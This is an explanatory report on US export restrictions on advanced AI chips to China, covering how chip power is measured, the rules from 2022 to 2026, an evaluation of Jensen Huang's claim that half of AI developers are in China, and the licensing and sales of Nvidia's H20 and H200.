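# US Chip Export Restrictions and China's AI Developers

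## What the restrictions cover and why chips matter to AI developers

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of its most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), to slow Chinese work on a technology with military uses. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and critics argue that the policy drives those developers away. According to The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, Huang has also warned that the restrictions encourage Chinese companies to build rivals to Nvidia's products.

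Nvidia is central to the dispute because most AI developers, including Chinese ones, train their models on its chips. The Chinese companies with the greatest demand for them include Alibaba, an online retailer with a big cloud-computing business; Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat; and ByteDance, which created TikTok. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are younger, smaller companies whose models compete with those of the leading American laboratories. Both publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Huawei, best known for telephones and network equipment, designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

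### Training, experiments and inference

The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and building or running it is mostly multiplication and addition. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) started out as hardware for video games. They suit AI because each one does thousands of these operations at once, and fast connections let thousands of chips work on one problem together.

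Training is the computation that produces a model. The chips pass text through the model, measure the error in its prediction of the next word, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this across an enormous body of text. Each number that a chip fetches from memory goes into many calculations, so the speed of the arithmetic usually limits how fast training runs.

Developers also need chips for the many small training runs they make before a large one, to compare designs and mixtures of data. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, argues in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that more computing power lets companies try more model designs and training methods. If that is right, a developer short of chips will have a smaller largest model and will have tested fewer ideas before training it.

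Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users, and it strains a different part of the chip. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip in this field, reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor spends nearly all of its time waiting for data. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, because they can then use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but IFP still names memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, as the usual bottleneck.

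During training, developers now often have a model attempt the same problems many times and then reinforce the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is inference, so training and inference are no longer clearly separate. IFP's *The H20 Problem* therefore urged the government to control chips that are good at inference, an ability that the existing measure of chip power largely misses.

### How the United States measures a chip

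That measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. These rules forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses without a government licence.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

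MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice one can multiply the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. BIS disregards the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

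An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* puts its speed at 148 trillion, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of both chips and halves the bit length, so their TPPs stay the same.

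Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a proxy for how modern a chip is, since newer designs fit more computation into less space. Without the density threshold, a buyer could build a powerful system from many efficient chips, each with a TPP below 4,800.

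BIS also created a lighter procedure for chips just under these limits. The exporter notifies the government, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence. The procedure applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls outside both ranges. Its TPP is 2,368, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would need a density below 1.6 to avoid the procedure too, so its logic would have to cover about 3,000 square millimetres, more than three times the area of the H100's processor.

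| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,400 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Power | 700 W | 400 W |

The memory figures, from Tom's Hardware, point to the main weakness of TPP, which is that it doesn't account for memory. The H20's TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but IFP estimates that the H20 is about 20% faster at inference, which is almost exactly its advantage in memory bandwidth.

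TPP can also mislead when comparing chips from different generations. Nvidia's GB300, from the newer Blackwell line, can perform 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. This gives it a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. At 8 bits, the shortest format that both chips support, the GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast. IFP found that, as of late 2025, developers were not yet using the 4-bit speed to train large models, so the smaller ratio better reflected what a buyer gained at that time.

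### One training run on two chips

A calculation shows what the gap in processing speed means for a developer. Suppose that training a large model takes 10^25 operations, and that the developer has 10,000 chips. Chips in a large cluster never reach their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from each other; 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. The time is the number of operations divided by the useful speed of the whole cluster:

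- H100: 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- H20: 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 148 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 16.9 million seconds, or about 195 days

A developer could finish twelve such runs in a year with the H100s, but just under two with the H20s. A mistake discovered near the end of a run could waste about six months of work on the H20s, compared with about four weeks on the H100s.

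A company can compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them, because TPP limits apply to each chip and don't cap how many permitted chips it may own. About 67,000 H20s would match the 29 days. At the 2025 price IFP uses, $11,500 each, they would cost around $770 million before servers, buildings and cables. The chips alone would draw about 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s. A large company can afford that, but it would need to find a supplier willing to sell it that many chips.

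The calculation also leaves out other factors, some of which favour the H20. A bigger cluster needs more network equipment and breaks down more often, so maintaining 40% utilisation is harder across 67,000 chips than across 10,000. But the H20 has more memory than the H100, and its direct links to neighbouring chips are just as fast. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both times without changing the ratio between them. Better algorithms, which export rules do not cover, reduce the number of operations needed. Chinese companies also had stocks of faster chips from before the restrictions, and CSET expected them to rely on these in the short term.

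### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the machinery for making advanced semiconductors, and the limits on chips took effect two weeks later. BIS justified the rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China used such chips to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses.

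The licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, from online retailers to weapons laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese government strategy for sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) "for military and civilian purposes". This description fits the rules better than the official one, since a limit on every chip buyer in a country will mostly affect commercial buyers.

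The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia therefore designed chips for China with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. According to CSET, BIS concluded that these chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density. It also extended the chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared chips would reach China through them.

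People were already making Huang's argument by then. In the public comments on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap that American companies left. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about controls that no other country matched and was trying to keep its own as focused as possible, but it widened them in the same document.

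In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in three tiers, and contained the first export controls on model weights, the parameters of a trained model, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. Nvidia publicly opposed the rule. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days before that date the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision on the grounds that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

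The decision affected only the Diffusion Rule, and the 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in force. But the text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster reports that companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also limited data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

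### Why the rules reach chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, so many reach customers without passing through the United States. The US controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies its export controls to listed products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Hardly any factory can make advanced chips without American equipment, so the US can restrict even a sale between two Asian companies.

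The restrictions also bind Chinese chip designers. Most use American design software, and those that do need a licence from BIS to send a factory such as TSMC the design file for a chip above the limits, even if no American company is party to the deal. Enforcement is the weak point because, as CSET explains, chip factories cannot screen design files for TPP or performance density and depend largely on what their customers tell them. In 2023 BIS gave the factories a warning sign that they have a duty to investigate: a design with both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor.

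Under the 2023 rule, a company headquartered in China also needs a licence for controlled chips wherever it wants to install them. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia and would judge a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad to train models that they could not train at home. However, the rule governed who could buy the chips, so a Chinese company could still rent H100s from an American or other foreign cloud provider. BIS left this option open until its rule of November 2026.

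## Are half of the world's AI developers in China?

No published count supports Jensen Huang's claim that half of the world's AI developers are in China. A similar claim, that half of AI researchers come from China, is nearly right, since about half of the authors at the field's leading conference took their first degree there. But many of them then moved abroad, and only a little over a third of the conference's authors work for Chinese organisations. Huang has said "half" of researchers who live in China, researchers who come from China and software developers, and the evidence differs for each group.

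### What Huang has said

In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang told investors that China had "half of the world's AI researchers based there" and concluded that whichever computing platform won China would be positioned to lead the world. The call, named for Nvidia's financial year, took place on 28 May 2025, seven weeks after new export controls had stopped the company's sales of the H20 in China.

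Huang's wording varied when he visited Beijing that July. Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO lauds China's AI development* (2025) reports that he called China home to 50 percent of the world's AI researchers, much as he had told investors. But zhangxinyue (2025), covering a briefing during the visit for the business site TMTPost, reports that he said China *trains* about half. That same month he also said that "50% of the world's AI developers are in China", as quoted in Briefly's *Jensen Huang says the US needs to win a key people battle*.

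By October 2025, Huang was talking about researchers again. He told an interviewer from the trading firm Citadel Securities that about half of them were in China (Fortune, 2025). Later that month, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, he said several times that half of them *come from* China (Chon, 2025, *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*). He was arguing there for immigration, and wanted the United States to keep attracting and retaining foreign students.

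Huang gave two more versions in the spring of 2026. In Fridman's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview, he said that half of AI researchers "are Chinese, plus or minus", and that most of them were still in China. A few weeks later he told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, that China has "50% of the world's AI researchers" and, later in the interview, that "50% of the AI developers are in China". He named no source in any of these remarks. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the world should build AI on American technology but did not include the figure.

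A developer's country of residence, country of origin and nationality can differ. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the career of Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in China, moved to the United States for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. A count by origin would always put him under China, but a count by place of work would put him under the United States in 2019 and under China now.

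Researchers also differ from developers. AI researchers produce new methods or results and usually publish them, so one can count researchers through their papers. AI developers build models or software. They include the engineers at DeepSeek and, on a loose definition, someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. Nvidia cares most about developers because the software they write for its chips gives customers a reason to keep buying those chips.

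### Counting the authors at one conference

The best evidence on researchers comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), an annual meeting that is probably the most prestigious in the field. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used it to estimate where leading AI researchers come from and where they go.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the procedure. For 2019, the researchers randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers the conference had accepted and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. They recorded where each author earned a first degree, where the author earned or was pursuing their highest degree, and where the author worked. They did the same for 2022 with 186 papers and 867 authors.

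MacroPolo treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. This is a sensible shortcut, since CVs rarely list nationality, but it misclassifies some people. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from an American university counts as American, and a foreigner with a first degree from a university in Shanghai counts as Chinese. MacroPolo also included Hong Kong in China but listed Taiwan separately.

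MacroPolo separately recorded the country where a person works and the country where their employer is headquartered. For example, a Tencent researcher in California works in the United States for a Chinese company. Both facts matter for export controls, which also apply to Chinese companies abroad.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. This was the latest edition of the best-known study when Huang began citing "half" in 2025, so it is the most likely source of his figure. But the 47% refers to where the authors studied. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in 2022, 28% of the authors worked at Chinese institutions and 42% at American ones. When Huang told investors that half of the world's AI researchers were "based there", the available evidence suggested that China's share was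 closer to a quarter.

A newer count is closer to his claim. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied MacroPolo's method to the conference of December 2025, using AI and manual searches to trace the almost 4,000 people who wrote 600 papers. It found that 51% had taken their first degree in China and 12% in the United States. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua's graduates made up 4% of the total, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American university on the list.

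According to the article, 37% of top researchers work in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. China has overtaken the United States on this measure, but its share is well short of half.

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The usual margin of error for a share near one half, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the sample size. MacroPolo reports a margin of 7 percentage points. It seems to have used its 186 papers as n, since using its 867 authors would give a margin of about 3 points. Counting papers is the cautious choice, because co-authors often come from the same university and so aren't independent draws. For the 600 papers of 2025, the same formula gives 4 points.

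The rise from 47% in 2022 to 51% in 2025 could therefore be noise, but the rise from 29% in 2019 is too large to be. If the figures come from the sample, China's 5-point lead over the United States as a place of work is also less certain than it looks, though sampling error is too small to explain the gap between 37% and 50%.

### From where people studied to where they work

The two sets of figures fit together with one multiplication:

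share working in China ≈ share who studied in China × share of those who work in China

"Studied" here refers to a first degree, and "work" includes doctoral study at Chinese universities. The proportion of Chinese-educated authors who were in China comes from Sheehan and Zhuang for 2019 and from The Economist for the later years.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
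| Of those, working in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Product of the two | 11% | 27% | 35% |
| Reported share working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Reported share working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |

The product should be slightly low, because it leaves out people who took their first degree elsewhere and now work in China. That could explain the whole two-point gap in 2025, but the two figures may also count different people. A chart in The Economist lists 5,763 researchers worldwide, with 2,152 (37%) for China and 1,810 (31%) for the United States. The sample contained only about 4,000 authors, so the chart must have another basis. Its total is much closer to the number of papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, which was 5,290 according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

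One entry per paper, probably for the lead author, would explain a total of that size. The article does separately report that, for the first time, more papers had lead authors in China than in America or Europe. If this reading is right, the 37% figure covers lead authors and the 35% figure covers all contributors. The choice between them makes little difference to Huang's claim.

If 68% of Chinese-educated researchers work in China, about 74% of the world's top researchers would have to take their first degree there before half of them worked there. If the Chinese-educated share stayed at 51%, virtually all of that group would have to work in China. Huang told Fridman that about half are Chinese and most of those are still in China, which matches the data well if "Chinese" means having a Chinese first degree. A few weeks later he told Patel that China "has" half of them, which is far from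 true.

China's share has risen to about 35% since 2019 because Chinese graduates make up more of the total and a higher proportion of them work in China. The two changes contributed about equally. China's share would have risen to 19% if the proportion working in China had stayed at 37%, and to 20% if Chinese graduates had stayed at 29% of the total.

Most Chinese-educated researchers who work outside China are in the United States. About 35% of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, the same share as have an American one. American institutions have 32% of all authors, so their Chinese-educated authors make up 11% of the world total. The 51% of authors who studied in China therefore consist of roughly 35 percentage points in China, 11 in the United States and 5 in other countries. In 2019, the share in the United States was 16 points, which was larger than the share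 in China.

The falling American share does not necessarily mean that researchers are leaving the United States, because the conference has nearly quadrupled in size. Multiplying each country's share of authors by the number of accepted papers shows that the American contribution doubled between 2019 and 2025, from the equivalent of about 840 papers to 1,690. China's grew about twelvefold, from 160 to 1,960.

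### Who stays and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, tested the idea of an exodus. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people who had earned their first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up all 100. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

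Of the 87 people, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. The ten who went to China included some influential people. Two, including Yang, founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities.

CSET's earlier study *Voices of Innovation* found the same rate for a wider group. It reported that 87% of the leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still at American institutions in September 2022.

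These results seem to conflict with figures in The Economist, but the two sources cover different groups of people. Among Chinese researchers who took a graduate degree abroad and presented at NeurIPS, The Economist's figures show that the share who had returned to China rose from 12% among 2019 presenters to 28% among 2025 presenters. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group, many of whom had settled in America by 2019, while The Economist's 2025 figure includes people who had finished their degrees recently and had less to keep them abroad. Both results can be right if established researchers mostly stay abroad and new graduates increasingly return to China.

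A bigger change is that fewer people go abroad to begin with. About three-fifths of the 2025 authors with a Chinese first degree continued their studies in China. Stanford HAI traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

There are reasons in both the United States and China. Chinese students in the United States have faced visa restrictions, delays and suspicion of espionage since 2018. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Chon reports that the number of Chinese students at American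 universities has fallen by more than 25% since its peak in 2019–20.

China has made itself more attractive to AI researchers. The Qiming Plan, a government recruitment programme, offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Chinese companies also now train models close to the best in the world, so graduates no longer have to emigrate to work on such models.

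The chip restrictions do not appear among these causes, and the dates suggest that they had little to do with the trend. Researchers submitted their papers for the December 2022 conference months before the first chip rule in October 2022, and China's share of the authors had already risen from 11% to 28%. In the three years after the rule, the proportion of Chinese-educated researchers who worked in China kept rising, from 58% to 68%. It might have risen faster if Chinese laboratories had been able to buy more chips, but the shortage clearly did not drive researchers out of the country in large numbers.

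### Counts that cover more publications

NeurIPS accepts only a small part of the world's AI research. Digital Science, a British company that sells research data, tried to cover nearly all of it using Dimensions, its database of publications, grants and patents. Ellis (2025) summarises the results for the company in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. In 2024, China had 30,000 active AI researchers and published as much on AI as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* cites the same report's figures of 20,000 researchers in the EU and 10,000 in the United States.

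China therefore has exactly half of the researchers in those three places. That comes closest to supporting Huang's "based there" claim, but the total leaves out Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and every other country. Adding any of them takes China's share below 50%.

The Economist cites Digital Science for a stronger claim, that China has more active researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. The published numbers don't support this, since the EU and the United States together match China's 30,000 even without Britain. The Economist may have had later or more exact data. Digital Science's announcement doesn't define "active", so it is hard to tell how many papers a person must publish, and over how many years, to be counted.

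Students make up 47% of AI researchers in China and about 30% in the West, according to The Economist, again citing Digital Science. Without students, the figures above fall to about 16,000 researchers in China and 21,000 in the other two combined, which lowers China's share of the three from 50% to 43%. Doctoral students can do important work, and some will become senior staff, but many will leave research after graduating.

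The American figure looks odd because it would mean that the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has half as many AI researchers as the EU. The data firm Dealroom, whose estimates are published by the technology investor Prosus, defines AI researchers by what their main role involves and estimates that there are about 50,000 in the United States and 55,000 in Europe. Its American total is five times Digital Science's. Digital Science's 30,000 for China and Dealroom's 50,000 for the United States aren't comparable, but the gap between the two American totals shows how much a country's rank can depend on the definition.

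### Why the research counts probably flatter China

All the counts that put China ahead rely on publications, and Chinese researchers have more reason to publish. The Economist points out that scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Chinese companies that release their models openly also tend to describe how they built them. The leading American companies increasingly keep their methods secret, so an engineer working on a frontier model at OpenAI may not appear in any of these counts. Some of China's gain since 2019 could be due to American companies publishing less, but conference data cannot show how much.

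Staff lists from the American companies offer a partial check, though they show where people come from rather than where they work. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5, its main model of 2025, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers alone could well be higher. According to a leaked list of the first members of Meta's "superintelligence lab", half were from China. Neither list supports Huang's statement to Patel that most of the researchers in "all of these AI labs" are Chinese.

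The choice of conference has effects that are harder to predict. NeurIPS concentrates on the theory and methods of neural networks, and MacroPolo chose it because those areas drove recent progress in AI. Someone who builds robots or designs medical software may publish elsewhere or not at all. MacroPolo preferred conference papers to citations partly because citation counts are easy to distort. It noted that studies based on citations give China a much larger share, especially when they include very many papers. The Digital Science report is one such study, and it credits China with more than 40% of the attention that AI papers receive worldwide.

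MacroPolo described NeurIPS authors as the "top-tier" fifth or so of researchers because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. But the conference judges papers rather than people, and researchers with a rejected paper may be as good as those with an accepted one. The number of authors per paper has also grown, from about four in the 2019 sample to nearly seven in 2025, so the recent count includes people further down the author lists of large teams. But MacroPolo found that, at least until 2022, the United States was by far the leading place to work for researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, roughly the best 2%.

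These biases mostly make China's share look larger than it is, so they weaken Huang's claim further. But the trend is in his favour: The Economist calculates that if the past decade's changes continue, top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. Projections like this are often wrong, but Huang's claim, which was plainly wrong for 2022 and is some way off for 2025, could come true within a few years.

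### Software developers

None of the evidence above concerns developers, although the version of the claim about them matters most to Nvidia's business. Existing counts of developers cover all software developers, not just those working on AI, and put China's share far below half.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, reports more than 180 million developers worldwide in its *Octoverse* (2025). It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* ranks the United States first, India second and China third. India has 21.9 million, according to SMEStreet's *India Becomes Second Largest Developer Community on GitHub*. China must have fewer, so its share of GitHub's developers is at most 12%.

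China does even worse when we count work instead of people. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, ranks countries by how many commits (saved changes to a project) their programmers made in 2025. The United States accounts for close to a quarter. India, Germany, Britain and Japan come next, and China isn't in the top five.

GitHub surely undercounts developers in China, because connections to the site from inside the country can be unreliable and many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a domestic alternative. But no plausible correction would raise China's share to half. At least 158 million of GitHub's developers are outside China, so China would need about that many of its own. Index.vn, citing the magazine ThinkChina, puts employment in China's whole information technology sector at a little over 5 million in 2023, compared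 with 2.8 million in the United States. Many GitHub users are students or hobbyists who would not appear in employment figures, but they would not make up a gap of 150 million.

AI developers may be distributed differently from developers in general. China's share of them is probably higher than 12%, because it produces a large amount of research and many open-weight models. GitHub counts 4.3 million AI projects, but its country ranking doesn't separate the people who work on them from other developers. Any count would also depend on whether "AI developers" means only people who train models or everyone who builds products on top of them. Huang has not explained which he means.

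Nvidia's only relevant number comes from a trade fair in Beijing on 16 July 2025, where Huang thanked "more than 1.5 million Chinese developers" for their part in the company's success, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang Visits China, Says "Chinese AI Is World-Class"*. These developers use Nvidia's products, and some may work on graphics or scientific simulation instead of AI. Huang told Fridman in 2026 that "several million developers" had written software for CUDA, the platform for programming Nvidia's chips. The Chinese share could be half if "several million" means three million, or a quarter if it means six million. Nvidia could settle that part of the question by publishing its number of registered developers by country.

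## The H20 and H200, two chips permitted for sale to China

Chinese AI developers can legally import an advanced Nvidia chip only if the US and Chinese governments both allow it. Since 2025 the United States has licensed two such chips for sale in China: the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, and the much stronger H200. The Chinese government then discouraged or held up most purchases of both. Nvidia sold less than $3.4 billion of the two chips in China under US licences between August 2025 and October 2026, compared with $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the United States began requiring a licence for them.

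### What each chip can do

Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, like the H100. The H20 is slow enough at arithmetic to stay under the American TPP limit, though its memory is faster than the H100's. The H200 does arithmetic exactly as fast as the H100 and has newer, larger memory, with 141 GB according to Nvidia's datasheet.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
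| TPP | about 2,400 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Training run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 chips | 195 days | 29 days |
| Time to read a 70 GB model once | 17.5 milliseconds | 14.6 milliseconds |

The last two rows use the same assumptions as the earlier H100 examples. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 in training, but only 20% faster when generating a reply for a single user.

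The H200's lead grows when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. With a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, the arithmetic on an H20 starts to take longer than the reading at about 37 simultaneous users. An H200 reaches that point at about 206. The H200 also has 71 GB free after loading the model, compared with 26 GB on the H20. The chips need this space to store intermediate results for each conversation. Reading those results also takes time, so long conversations suit the H20 better than this calculation suggests.

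A Chinese laboratory with 10,000 H20s could run a finished model for its customers, generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and do small experimental training runs. With the same number of H200s, it could also train several large models a year. The H200 is still old hardware, since Nvidia's American customers have moved on to the Blackwell generation and began receiving its successor, Vera Rubin, in the autumn of 2026.

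### The H20 loses and regains its licence

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that month that the government was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20's TPP had not risen, so the new requirement relied on other measures. *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, published in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, mentions limits of 1.4 terabytes a second for memory bandwidth and 300 gigabytes a second for connections between chips. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit. The government had in effect started to restrict inference as well as training. Huang told investors that Nvidia could not reduce the Hopper design any further to comply.

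The government gave Nvidia no time to sell its existing stock. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, the company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 12% of its data-centre revenue. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy.

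Nvidia's lost sales total $10.5 billion over the two quarters. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to that would count some of the same chips twice, because the charge covers the cost of chips and parts that Nvidia had planned to use for those sales.

The ban hurt Chinese companies' ability to serve models much more than their ability to train them. At $11,500 each, the price that the Institute for Progress uses, $10.5 billion would have bought about 900,000 H20s. Together, those chips would have matched about 140,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput but more than a million in memory bandwidth.

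Nvidia sold some of the stock to other buyers, although Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, had told investors in May that the H20 had no market outside China. In the next quarter, the company sold no H20s to customers based in China but about $650 million worth elsewhere (Nvidia, 2025).

On 15 July 2025, Huang announced in Beijing that the US government had approved H20 sales again. He told reporters that the chip's high memory bandwidth made it a great fit for DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the approval to talks over rare earths. China had restricted exports of these metals, which are used in magnets and electronics.

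In August the Trump administration asked for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China in return for allowing them, and it reached a similar arrangement with AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Kress described the 15% as an "expectation" that the government had not written into any regulation. Nvidia warned its shareholders that such a request could lead to lawsuits and raise its costs. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be one reason the government never put the arrangement into a rule.

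By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases. Gordon writes that Bloomberg and the Financial Times both reported in August that officials were pressing companies, especially those with links to the government, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Kress still thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the quarter to October if political tensions eased.

The August licences led to almost no H20 sales. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress says that large orders "never materialized" and blames geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, reports about $60 million in total H20 revenue under those licences. The government's 15% share would have been $9 million.

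### The United States licenses a stronger chip

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In April 2025, his administration had blocked the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP.

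BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. Until then, it had normally refused applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China. Under the new rule, it judges each application on its merits, subject to conditions on security and supply. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. It limits the volume of a chip sold to China to half the volume that the exporter sells in the United States.

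The licences also require every H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass an inspection in the United States before Nvidia can send it to a Chinese customer. The US government charges a 25% import tariff when the chips enter the country, and so gets its share without taxing exports. Nvidia pays the full tariff because it has not managed to pass any of it on to its customers.

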